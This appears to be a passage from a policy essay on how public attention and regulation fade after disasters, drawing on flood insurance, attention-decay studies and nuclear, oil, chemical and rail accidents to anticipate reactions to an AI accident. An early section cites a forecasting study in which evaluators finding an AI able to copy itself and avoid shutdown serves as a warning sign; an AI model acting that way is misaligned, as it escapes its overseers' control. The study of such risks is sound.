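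In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a forecasting study by Tetlock and colleagues. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some not. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12 per cent. Weeks of discussion changed neither group's estimate much. The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would change the participants' minds.

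The sceptics expected to change their views more if evaluators found an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown than if AI incidents killed 100,000 people. The finding would bear directly on whether AI could escape human control, while a disaster on that scale could result from misuse or carelessness, so they gave the disaster less weight despite its greater harm.

Answers of this kind have to obey a rule of probability. Let P(C) be the chance of catastrophe and P(E) the chance of the evaluators' finding. Then

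P(C) = P(E) × P(C if E happens) + P(not E) × P(C if E does not happen).

If P(C) is roughly 0.1 per cent and P(C if E happens) is the sceptics' figure of 1 per cent, P(E) cannot be more than 10 per cent, because P(E) multiplied by P(C if E happens) cannot exceed P(C). Suppose a sceptic put P(E) at 5 per cent. The finding would raise their estimate of the danger tenfold, but if it had not appeared by 2030, their estimate should fall by almost half, to about 0.05 per cent. Sceptics who would raise their estimate on seeing certain evidence must therefore lower it if that evidence does not appear. This rule applies to each person's own answers and may not hold exactly for a group's typical figures.

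Nobody yet knows whether the sceptics correctly predicted how their beliefs would change. Although they were predicting beliefs rather than happiness, they could make a mistake like that of the Texas voters, who did not foresee how quickly they would warm to a governor they had opposed. When evaluators report a system that can copy itself, a sceptic might decide that the test was artificial, or that avoiding shutdown for an hour isn't what they had meant. The researchers could check by asking the same 22 people whether the attack on Hugging Face met any of the conditions they had agreed on, and how likely they now think a catastrophe is.

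## How fast attention and worry fade, and what remains

Researchers can measure how long past public reactions to accidents lasted, even if people are poor at predicting them. Records of what people did, such as buying insurance or looking something up, are especially useful because people did these things without a pollster reminding them of the event.

### Flood insurance

Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods. Homeowners who want flood coverage buy a separate policy at rates the federal government sets, and it lapses unless they pay again each year. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) used the number of policies to measure how likely people thought another flood was.

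The main analysis covered 1990 to 2007. A community counted as hit if the president declared a flood disaster in its county and the government paid for repairs or clean-up there. Gallagher compared the number of policies per person in each community with the number in the year before its flood. The comparison adjusted for permanent differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a particular year, such as a recession. After those adjustments, chance largely determined which communities a flood hit in a given year.

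In the year of a flood, communities had 8 per cent more flood insurance policies per person than the year before. The increase peaked at 9 per cent a year later, then shrank steadily until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero.

The danger had hardly changed in the meantime. Most communities already had decades of flood records, so one more flood gave residents little new information. Gallagher calculated how homeowners would have changed their estimates of flood risk if they had considered every flood since 1958. Their insurance purchases did not match that calculation, and they behaved as if only recent floods counted. When a second flood hit the same community, purchases jumped and declined in the same way.

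Insurance purchases rose no more after expensive floods than after cheap ones. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance. Their increase was about a third as large and lasted six years. It was no larger where the two communities had similar flood histories, so news coverage can apparently change behaviour even when it has little bearing on viewers' own risk.

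The decline may reflect population turnover as well as forgetting, because newcomers who never saw the flood gradually replace people who did. Purchases fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones. However, counties that attracted many new residents did not differ significantly from the rest, and the data do not show whether people whose policies lapsed had moved away. Turnover also affects legislatures, as members who remember an accident retire or lose their seats.

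*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), which covers Georgia between 1978 and 2010, also found that floods increased purchases only temporarily. Still, nine years is much longer than the effect of wildfires on support for climate action, which disappeared within a year. One possible reason is that insurers send policyholders a renewal notice every year, while voters get no regular reminder of their earlier opinions.

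### Two speeds of forgetting

Attention fades much faster than insurance purchases do. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) counted daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. In all five categories, views typically fell steeply for 10 or 11 days and much more slowly after that. News coverage fades in a similar way. According to *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021), the extra mentions after a public figure's death fall below that person's normal level of coverage after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

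The scale of a disaster seems to affect how many people notice it more than how long they stay interested. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, found that the steep fall in interest after an air crash lasted about three to ten days, however many people had died. A higher death toll raised peak views on English Wikipedia, but only in crashes that killed more than about 40 people. For the same number of deaths, a crash involving a North American airline drew nearly 50 times as many views as one involving an African airline.

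Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed a formula for two-speed forgetting in 2019. They assumed that attention comes from two sources. People talk about something while it is new, which they call communicative memory, and later come across it in records, which they call cultural memory. Talk fades quickly, but some of it leads people to create records, which fade slowly. The attention left at time t is then

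S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)].

N is the initial attention, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) defines p as the rate at which communicative memory disappears altogether, r as the rate at which it passes into cultural memory, and q as the rate at which cultural memory disappears. The first term inside the brackets shrinks faster than the second.

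Candia and colleagues tested the formula on scientific papers, patents, songs, films and athletes' biographies. The decay rates they found are far too slow for accidents, since even songs stay in communicative memory for about five and a half years. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) fitted the same formula to tweets about Atlantic hurricanes. The fast part of attention halved every 1.3 days on average, and the slow part halved every 23 days in the median storm.

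Attention can last longer when the harm continues. Hurricane Maria devastated Puerto Rico in September 2017, and its hashtag took 175 days to collect 90 per cent of its mentions that year. The hashtag for Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas a month earlier, took about 15 days. Arnold and colleagues attribute the difference to the long emergency in Puerto Rico. At its peak, Maria received less than a fifth of the attention that Harvey did.

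### How much attention is left when a law passes

The hurricane rates allow a rough estimate of how much attention remains when a law passes. A half-life of 1.3 days means that p + r = ln 2 / 1.3 ≈ 0.53 per day, and one of 23 days means that q = ln 2 / 23 ≈ 0.03 per day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the slow part makes up 10 per cent of attention at the peak, which implies that r is about 0.05. After a few weeks the fast part has practically gone, and the share of attention left after t days is

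S(t) / N ≈ 0.10 × 2^(−t/23).

After three months, or 91 days, this gives 0.10 × 2^(−91/23) ≈ 0.0064, or 0.64 per cent of the peak.

Igarashi and colleagues use a different formula, in which the slow part takes longer and longer to halve:

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α).

C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of the fast and slow parts, and β and α set how quickly each fades. For air accidents, the median values are β = 0.45 and α = 0.31, and the slow part becomes larger than the fast one on about day 10. If C₁ is 1, C₂ must be about 0.023 for the two parts to be equal on that day.

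| Time since the peak | Left, using hurricane tweets | Left, using views of air-accident articles | A law that took about this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.64% | 0.56% | The 1962 drug amendments, counted from the front-page story about Frances Kelsey |
| 8 months | 0.007% | 0.41% | The 1938 drug law, counted from the first reports of elixir deaths |
| 17 months | Less than 0.00001% | 0.33% | The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, counted from the Exxon Valdez spill |

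The two estimates almost agree at three months, but at eight months one is about 60 times the other. The choice of formula matters a great deal over such periods, but the data give little basis for choosing. In the Wikipedia study, the formula with the ever-slower tail explained 85 per cent of the variation in views of a typical air-accident article, while one with two exponential parts explained 82 per cent. Both figures for 17 months also lie beyond the period the researchers observed.

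On either estimate, attention had fallen more than 99 per cent from its peak before any of these laws passed. Attention may have faded more slowly in the age of newspapers, and a drop in views does not prove that people stopped caring, since people who have read about a crash have little reason to read about it again. But the public was probably no longer gripped by the Exxon Valdez 17 months after the spill. These figures suggest that public interest rarely lasts until the vote, which is as long as defenders of warning shots sometimes say it needs to last. They also suggest that a bill can pass without that interest if enough legislators and organised groups are still working on it.

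Attention can also return. Senator Kefauver revived interest in thalidomide by leaking Kelsey's story, and a new accident can revive interest in an old one. *Memory Remains* (2016) describes how a pilot's deliberate crash of a Germanwings airliner in March 2015 sent readers to the Wikipedia article on American Airlines Flight 587, which had crashed in 2001. Neither article linked to the other, so readers evidently connected the two crashes themselves. Such connections may help explain why policy windows tend to open as experience of the same problem accumulates.

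If attention now fades faster than it did in the 2010s, estimates from that decade overstate how long it lasts. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) drew on a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed among the 50 most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics were as popular at their peaks as before, but they rose and fell faster. The researchers found a similar acceleration in Google searches, Reddit discussions, film ticket sales and a century of books. They found almost none in scientific citations or Wikipedia traffic, so estimates based on Wikipedia may be less outdated than those based on Twitter. The study measured how quickly crowds move between topics, so it does not show that individuals concentrate less well than they used to.

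### Why people stop paying attention

Attention could fade because people get used to an event emotionally, because other news displaces it, or because they discover that doing something about it would be expensive. The cause matters to campaigners because a reminder could win back people whom other news has distracted, but would do less for people who no longer feel strongly. Campaigners may need a cheaper proposal for those who object to the price.

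The discovery of costs, which Downs emphasised, cannot explain most of the early decline in attention. On the formula above, views of a typical air-accident article fall by about 98 per cent by the tenth day, long before anyone has worked out what a new law would cost. Views also fall about as fast after a famous person's death as after a terrorist attack, although a famous person's death rarely leads anyone to propose an expensive response.

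Flood insurance also suggests that cost isn't the main explanation. A flood does not raise a homeowner's premium, and between 1996 and 2005 premiums rose by no more than about 1.5 per cent a year on average after inflation. Homeowners knew the price when they signed up, and many still let their policies lapse. After several years without a flood, they may have decided that the cover wasn't worth the money, but their view of the risk had changed rather than the price. Costs probably matter more in politics, where the industries that would have to pay for a rule make sure that legislators hear about the cost.

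There is stronger evidence that other news displaces an event. If it does, people should lose interest sooner when something unrelated happens at the same time. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg tested this in 2007 with about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The American government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with another big story, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics do not affect how much help disaster victims need, so the Games probably pushed disasters out of the news and officials responded to the coverage. The mathematical model of Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also includes competition between topics, as well as the boredom people feel as they consume more about the same subject.

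In the diary study of the September 11 attacks, people whose daily moods had recovered still reported strong feelings when researchers raised the subject. This suggests that emotional adaptation is not the main reason reactions fade, because it would have weakened those feelings too. Adaptation may be faster after an incident that kills nobody.

A pollster could separate the three causes after an AI accident by asking the same people three questions every month: which issues matter most to them, how they feel about the accident, and whether they would accept a new rule at a stated cost. If only the answers to the first question changed, competing news would be the likely cause. Weaker feelings about the accident would suggest adaptation. If support for the rule fell only after the government published an estimate of its cost, the best explanation would be that people had discovered what the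 rule would cost.

### The ratchet and the sine curve

A new agency's employees, and often outside groups that benefit from its work, have reasons to defend it and its budget after the public has moved on. The economic historian Robert Higgs described the cumulative effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to Econlib's summary, the US government raised taxes, started spending programmes and took on regulatory powers during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. It gave up much of this power after each crisis, but never all of it. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. Crises also wore down traditional barriers to the growth of government, according to the Independent Institute's summary of the book.

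The economist Tyler Cowen objects that governments would have grown anyway. He points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy (quoted in Econlib, 2014). His objection undermines the ratchet as an explanation of the overall size of government much more than it undermines the narrower claim that an agency, once created, tends to survive.

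Financial regulation has often been less durable. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which regulation rises and falls like a wave. Investors are numerous and poorly organised, so banks and other financial firms usually have more influence over the rules. A crash gives politicians a reason to organise investors and pass a reform. After the crisis, the firms regain their influence. Regulators then implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back.

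Coffee applied this account to the Dodd-Frank Act when the act was less than two years old. Congress had passed it in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The forecast was at least partly right. Coffee (2018) reported that American financial legislation and regulation had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012. The government had even weakened the act's requirement for stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a severe downturn, although Coffee thought this requirement might be the act's most useful provision.

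Roberta Romano, another law professor, sees the same legislation as evidence of a ratchet. She argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress passes flawed laws after financial crises and then finds them hard to repeal, because American checks and balances favour the status quo. Econlib also cites Dodd-Frank as a recent example of Higgs's ratchet.

Both sides can be right about Dodd-Frank, because a law can remain in force while governments exempt firms from it or enforce it less. Anyone who checks only whether a statute still exists will conclude that the response survived. The weakening is also easy to miss because it happens in technical rules and agency budgets, after nearly all public attention has faded and when the regulated firms are among the few still watching.

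### Airport security after September 11

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. Ten weeks after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed a law that gave this work to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and charged passengers a security fee to help pay for it. Regulators also made airlines fit reinforced cockpit doors.

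The TSA was still running airport screening in 2025, so it easily passes the five-year test. Individual rules have also lasted. In March 2013 the agency announced that it would let passengers carry small pocketknives again so that screeners could concentrate on explosives. Flight attendants' unions, airlines and members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan in June. In 2006 it began requiring all passengers to take off their shoes, and it ended that requirement only in July 2025.

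The difference from finance is partly due to who pays. The cost of airport screening is spread across millions of passengers, who each lose a few dollars and some time, while the screeners, equipment makers and unions that want to keep it are organised. In banking, the firms that pay for regulation are organised, while the public that benefits is not. Rules for AI developers would be more like bank regulation, because a few large companies would bear most of the cost. A law that funded permanent inspectors or required testing by outside firms would create groups with a reason to defend it, though they might defend useless procedures as firmly as useful ones.

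Aviation is also an unusually favourable case for the ratchet. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and terrorists kept trying to destroy airliners, using a shoe bomb in December 2001, plotting to use liquid explosives in 2006 and hiding a bomb in underwear in 2009. These attempts led to the rules on shoes and liquids and to the wider use of body scanners, so the agency's survival never depended on inertia alone.

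Even airport security shows signs of the decay that Coffee describes. In 2014 the government raised the security fee for a one-way trip to $5.60, from $2.50 for a nonstop flight. But Congress diverted part of the money, soon more than $1 billion a year, to reducing the federal deficit. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers who queued at the checkpoints every week could not have known how often screeners failed. It is uncertain whether screening had become worse, because screeners had also missed weapons in tests before 2001, and the tests were too different to compare.

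## Nuclear, oil, chemical and rail accidents

New rules for reactors, oil rigs, chemical plants and railways fall mainly on a small number of organised companies, as rules for AI developers would. Accidents in these industries are therefore a better guide to reactions to an AI accident than airport security is. Some also form rough pairs, in which one accident led to a lasting law and a similar one did not.

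### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments indicated that it was closed, so the operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency supply, and one of the plant's two reactor cores partly melted. About 140,000 people left the area, according to the newsletter The Option Space.

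The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, says the Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The NRC nevertheless imposed new requirements on plant design, operator training and staffing. It also stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant and created a separate enforcement office. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, it issued a rule on emergency planning.

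Much of this was already in preparation. The resident inspector programme dates from 1977, and in December 1978, three months before the meltdown, a government task force recommended emergency planning zones around reactors.

Birkland concludes that Three Mile Island led to less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because the accident's effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already highly polarised. But Congress and a regulator can respond very differently to the same accident, and the NRC lists many reforms that followed Three Mile Island. It already had the authority to write new rules, so it did not need a majority in a divided Congress. The rules are a matter of record, but the NRC is judging its own work when it says the reforms made reactors much safer.

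The industry moved faster than the regulator. In October 1979, President Carter's commission on the accident recommended that companies develop their own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, the companies had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts. INPO inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Members have a strong reason to police one another, because an accident at one company's reactor could lead the government to close everyone else's. A reactor owner that ignores INPO also risks higher insurance premiums. INPO has lasted more than four decades, but that is only mildly encouraging for voluntary commitments on AI, because AI companies that break them usually face no comparable penalty.

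American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident, which people often blame for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities expected and construction costs and interest rates rose. After the accident, Carter's commission warned that the industry and its regulator would destroy public confidence, and with it nuclear power, unless they changed fundamentally. They did change, and utilities still ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Because this was a warning in Schubert's sense, the lack of orders does not show whether the commission was right.

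### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April.

Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to tell others promptly about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help. Both are still in force, but neither regulates how a country designs or runs its reactors, so they addressed the Soviet silence much better than the danger of another explosion. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

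The Option Space argues that the 1986 conventions would probably have taken much longer without the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had legal drafters, technical experts and the Soviet Union as a member. The agency also already had voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and information sharing, which it drew up after Three Mile Island and published in 1984 and 1985. Although Three Mile Island led to no treaty, these guidelines helped prepare the two 1986 conventions. Nuclear operators likewise used INPO as the model for the worldwide association they founded after Chernobyl.

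Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating in 2011 but led only to a non-binding international action plan. One reason may be that the conventions on notification and assistance already existed. The cautious Swiss response to the flood of 1876 had a similar explanation.

### How far nuclear opinion moved

Polls show a larger reaction to Chernobyl than to either of the other accidents. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, collected national polls from 1977 to 2016 and calculated

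acceptance = share in favour ÷ (share in favour + share opposed).

The score excludes people with no opinion, and 0.5 means equal numbers of supporters and opponents. The median change from the year before an accident to the year after was −0.109 for Three Mile Island, −0.333 for Chernobyl and −0.165 for Fukushima. In an evenly divided country, the median change would have left about five opponents for every supporter after Chernobyl and two after Fukushima. The comparison is rough because the data cover 11 countries for Three Mile Island, 17 for Chernobyl and 32 for Fukushima.

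These figures contradict a prediction from April 2011, when analysts at the bank UBS called Fukushima the most serious accident ever for the credibility of nuclear power. By this measure, Fukushima was only half as serious as Chernobyl. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), a poll in 23 countries that summer, also found little effect on British and American views.

For *Acceptance of nuclear power* (2013), Siegrist and Visschers surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, immediately after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and again that October. Average support for nuclear power fell moderately. Those who had been relatively favourable before the accident mostly remained so, and people's earlier attitudes strongly influenced how they judged energy policies afterwards. This supports Branwen's view that people decide for themselves whether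 an event is a warning, though even a moderate average shift can change the result of a close vote.

Surveys covering more countries are less reliable because they ask people to recall how their views changed. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance of nuclear energy* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) used a survey of 42 countries that began after the accident and asked respondents how their views had changed. Bauer and colleagues compared those answers with polls from before and after the accident and found that people had overstated the change. Americans had the same difficulty recalling how society changed during the pandemic.

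Researchers also disagree about which countries reacted most. Kim and colleagues found that support fell more in countries farther from Fukushima, perhaps because people there had less reliable information. Bauer and colleagues left out Japan, used the historical polls and found no reliable effect of distance. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* used survey answers from 41 countries and found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan. It also found that press freedom made no difference, whereas Kim and colleagues found larger falls where governments put pressure on the media.

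A country's reaction to Chernobyl was a better predictor of its reaction to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84 across 11 countries. However, Italy reacted most strongly to both accidents and may account for much of that correlation. Reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had a correlation of only 0.08, so a country's reaction to one accident did not consistently predict its reaction to the next.

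Public acceptance of nuclear power eventually rose again after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. After Chernobyl, it rose particularly from the mid-1990s. In the United States, Gallup found that 44 per cent of adults favoured nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025, one point below the record set a year before Fukushima. In 2023, polls by Japan's *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper showed a majority for restarting reactors, for the first time since the accident. High energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the need to cut carbon emissions probably did more to change people's minds than the passage of time.

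### Germany, Switzerland and Japan after Fukushima

Germany closed all its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima meltdowns, which harmed nobody in Germany. A law that took effect in August 2011, five months after the accident, shut eight reactors immediately and set a deadline for the rest (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). The last three closed in April 2023, less than four months after that deadline and during an energy crisis. The law revived a phase-out that a previous government had legislated in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' operating lives only months before the accident.

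In June 2026 former plant managers urged the government to restart some of the reactors, citing a report that estimated up to 14 could run again. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported further calls by experts in November for a change of energy policy. But the managers conceded that the plants' owners have no interest in running them under current rules, and contractors are already taking the reactors apart. Parliament could repeal the phase-out quickly, but any dismantled reactors would have to be rebuilt. This makes a rule that requires dismantling much harder to reverse than one that only forbids new construction.

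Two months after the Fukushima accident, Switzerland's government and parliament decided to phase out nuclear power, although Siegrist and Visschers found only a moderate change in public opinion. In 2017, voters approved a ban on new reactors that took effect in January 2018 and let existing plants keep running as long as they were safe. Meanwhile, *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that media coverage of the benefits of nuclear energy had returned to about its earlier level.

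On 18 June 2026, parliament voted to lift the ban. The lower house had first voted 100 to 97 to send the bill back to the government, but reversed its position three days later by 100 to 98, according to ee-news.ch's *Parlament* (2026). Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and collected more than 131,800, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The referendum will take place on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*). The ban easily met the five-year threshold for a lasting policy response, but it could still end after about nine years.

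In Japan, where about 160,000 people fled their homes, the government created a new regulator in 2012 and imposed tougher safety standards in July 2013. It also planned to give up nuclear power during the 2030s, but the governing party lost the December 2012 election and the next government dropped the plan. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that 15 of the country's 54 reactors had restarted by June 2026. One is at the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to the company that ran the Fukushima plant. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants more of them running during the current oil crisis.

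After the Fukushima accident, Japan kept its new safety standards but abandoned its plan to phase out nuclear power, while Germany completed its phase-out. Japan has almost no oil or gas of its own, and the party that won the 2012 election had built up the nuclear industry over decades. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law nine years before the accident. These differences predict the two outcomes far better than distance from the accident does.

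### Two oil spills

The tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Nobody died in the accident, but television audiences saw oil-soaked otters and seabirds for weeks. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill.

The spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, mainly over whether federal law should override state laws that made polluters pay more. In 1986 Congress had created a clean-up fund without authorising anyone to spend it. Three more spills in American waters within about a day in June 1989 added to the pressure to act. The final act, which both chambers passed unanimously, left the state laws in place. It made companies pay for clean-up and damage, and it required tankers to have double hulls. The last single-hulled ships had to be phased out by 2015, and the industry met that deadline.

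The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil into the Gulf of Mexico as the Exxon Valdez had spilled in Alaska in 1989. For weeks, live video from the seabed showed the oil pouring out. President Obama told *Politico* that June that the spill would shape for many years how Americans thought about energy and the environment, much as September 11 had shaped their view of foreign policy.

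Polls did not support this. In March 2010, before the Deepwater Horizon spill, Gallup found that 50 per cent of Americans put energy production ahead of protecting the environment, while 43 per cent put the environment first. In May the environment led by 55 to 39, but by March 2011 energy was ahead again, by 50 to 41. The Senate gave up on a climate bill in July 2010, while the spill was still in the news. It also never voted on a House bill to tighten offshore safety and remove the limit on what companies pay for spill damage. In 2012 Congress did pass a law that helped the victims by sending most of the fines to the Gulf states, but it did not make rigs safer.

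Safety reform came from the Interior Department instead. In October 2010, six months after the explosion, it required offshore companies to run formal safety-management programmes. It had proposed a version of this rule in June 2009. The department did not issue a stricter rule on blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, until April 2016. The Trump administration loosened that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored parts of it in 2023.

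The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 may itself have reduced the demand for new rules. BP, which owned the well, agreed to pay $20.8 billion in a civil settlement that rested partly on the act, so legislators could tell voters that the polluter was already paying. The 1938 drug law, also passed after a disaster, had proved similarly useful in the thalidomide case.

### Bhopal and West, Texas

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods. Several thousand people died within days, and some estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000. The American company Union Carbide owned most of the business that ran the plant, and made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical at Institute sent more than 100 people to hospital.

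Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. The act requires companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they store and to report publicly each year how much toxic material they release. It does not require them to store or release less, but reported releases fell by more than 40 per cent over the following decade.

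Here again, the proposal predated the accident. Philadelphia had adopted a right-to-know ordinance in 1981 and New Jersey a state law in 1983. Congress also had to renew the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, so supporters could attach their proposal to a bill that was likely to pass. Even so, one broad version of the reporting requirement survived in the House by only 212 votes to 211. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxed the reporting rules in 2006, but Congress reversed that in 2009.

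On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, set off a large store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had reported the ammonium nitrate to state officials under the 1986 law, but federal investigators found that the firefighters had not understood the danger of an explosion.

President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August. The EPA published a rule in January 2017, 45 months after the explosion and one week before Obama left office. The Trump administration delayed it, lost in court over the delay, and repealed most of it in 2019. The Biden administration issued a stricter version in March 2024, and a year later Trump's EPA announced that it would reconsider that version.

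None of these versions added ammonium nitrate, the substance that had exploded, to the list of chemicals that the programme covers. It also became harder to say who was to blame in 2016, when federal agents concluded that somebody had started the fire deliberately, although safety investigators had been unable to determine the cause. The EPA later cited the agents' conclusion as a reason to weaken the rule.

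### Rail accidents

In September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later. Both chambers of Congress had passed versions of it before the crash, and the rail-safety programme was a decade overdue for renewal. The act gave railways until the end of 2015 to install a system that can stop a train automatically. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020.

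A runaway oil train killed 47 people in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. In May 2015 the US and Canadian governments jointly announced standards for stronger tank cars. The American rule also required an advanced type of brake on some oil trains, but the Transportation Department repealed that part in 2018.

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and officials decided to burn off vinyl chloride from five tank cars. Nobody died, but pictures of the black cloud over the town appeared around the world. Many people blamed the repeal of a brake requirement, but the head of the federal investigation pointed out that the requirement would not have applied to this train.

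Ohio's senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J. D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act within a month. President Biden welcomed it, and a Senate committee approved it 16 to 11 in May. Railways lobbied against several of its requirements, including those on crew size, and most Republicans on the committee opposed it. The full Senate never voted on the bill, which expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

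Two narrower rules passed in 2024. One generally requires at least two crew members on a train, and the other requires railways to give emergency services immediate electronic information about hazardous cargo. The government had proposed the crew rule in July 2022, and Congress had ordered the cargo rule in 2015. The East Palestine derailment may have sped them up, but both were already in progress.

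### The record compared

The table shows the months from each accident to the adoption of the rule named or, for Germany and Japan, to the date the rule took effect.

| Event | Harm | Main binding rule | Months to rule | Furthest stage | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands of deaths | US right-to-know law | 22 | Survival | In force; weakened in 2006 and restored in 2009 |
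| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable health effects | NRC emergency-planning rule | 17 | Survival | Emergency planning still required; Trump ordered a wholesale review of NRC rules in 2025 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths; up to 4,000 expected | Two international conventions | 5 | Survival | In force |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Oil Pollution Act | 17 | Survival | In force |
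| Chatsworth, 2008 | 25 deaths | Rail Safety Improvement Act | 1 | Survival | In force; main deadline slipped by five years |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths; a far larger spill | Blowout-preventer rule | 72 | Enforcement | Weakened in 2019, partly restored in 2023 |
| Fukushima, 2011: Germany | None in Germany | Nuclear phase-out law | 5 | Survival | All power reactors closed |
| Fukushima, 2011: Switzerland | None in Switzerland | Ban on new reactors | 74 | Survival | Voters decide in February 2027 |
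| Fukushima, 2011: Japan | About 160,000 people fled | New safety standards | 28 | Survival | In force; 15 reactors have restarted |
| West, Texas, 2013 | 15 deaths | EPA chemical-safety rule | 45 | Adopted rule | Mostly repealed in 2019, replaced in 2024, under reconsideration from 2025 |
| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | 47 deaths | US tank-car and brake rule | 22 | Survival, in part | Brake requirement repealed in 2018 |
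| East Palestine, 2023 | No deaths | Cargo-information rule | 17 | Adopted rule | Too recent for the five-year test; the main bill died |

The time from an accident to a rule depends heavily on which rule one counts. Counting the safety-management rule would give six months for Deepwater Horizon, and counting the political decision to leave nuclear power would give two months for Switzerland.

### What explains the differences

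The number of deaths explains very little about whether an accident leads to a new law. The Exxon Valdez spill killed nobody and led to a sweeping law, while Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and led to no new safety law. The Swiss flood record gave the same result. Shocking pictures do not explain the difference either. Viewers saw plenty of them in 1989, 2010 and 2023, but only the 1989 accident led Congress to change safety law. Birkland's contrast between the visible damage of an oil spill and the intangible effects of Three Mile Island may explain why Congress paid attention, but it cannot explain why one highly visible spill led to a law and the next did not.

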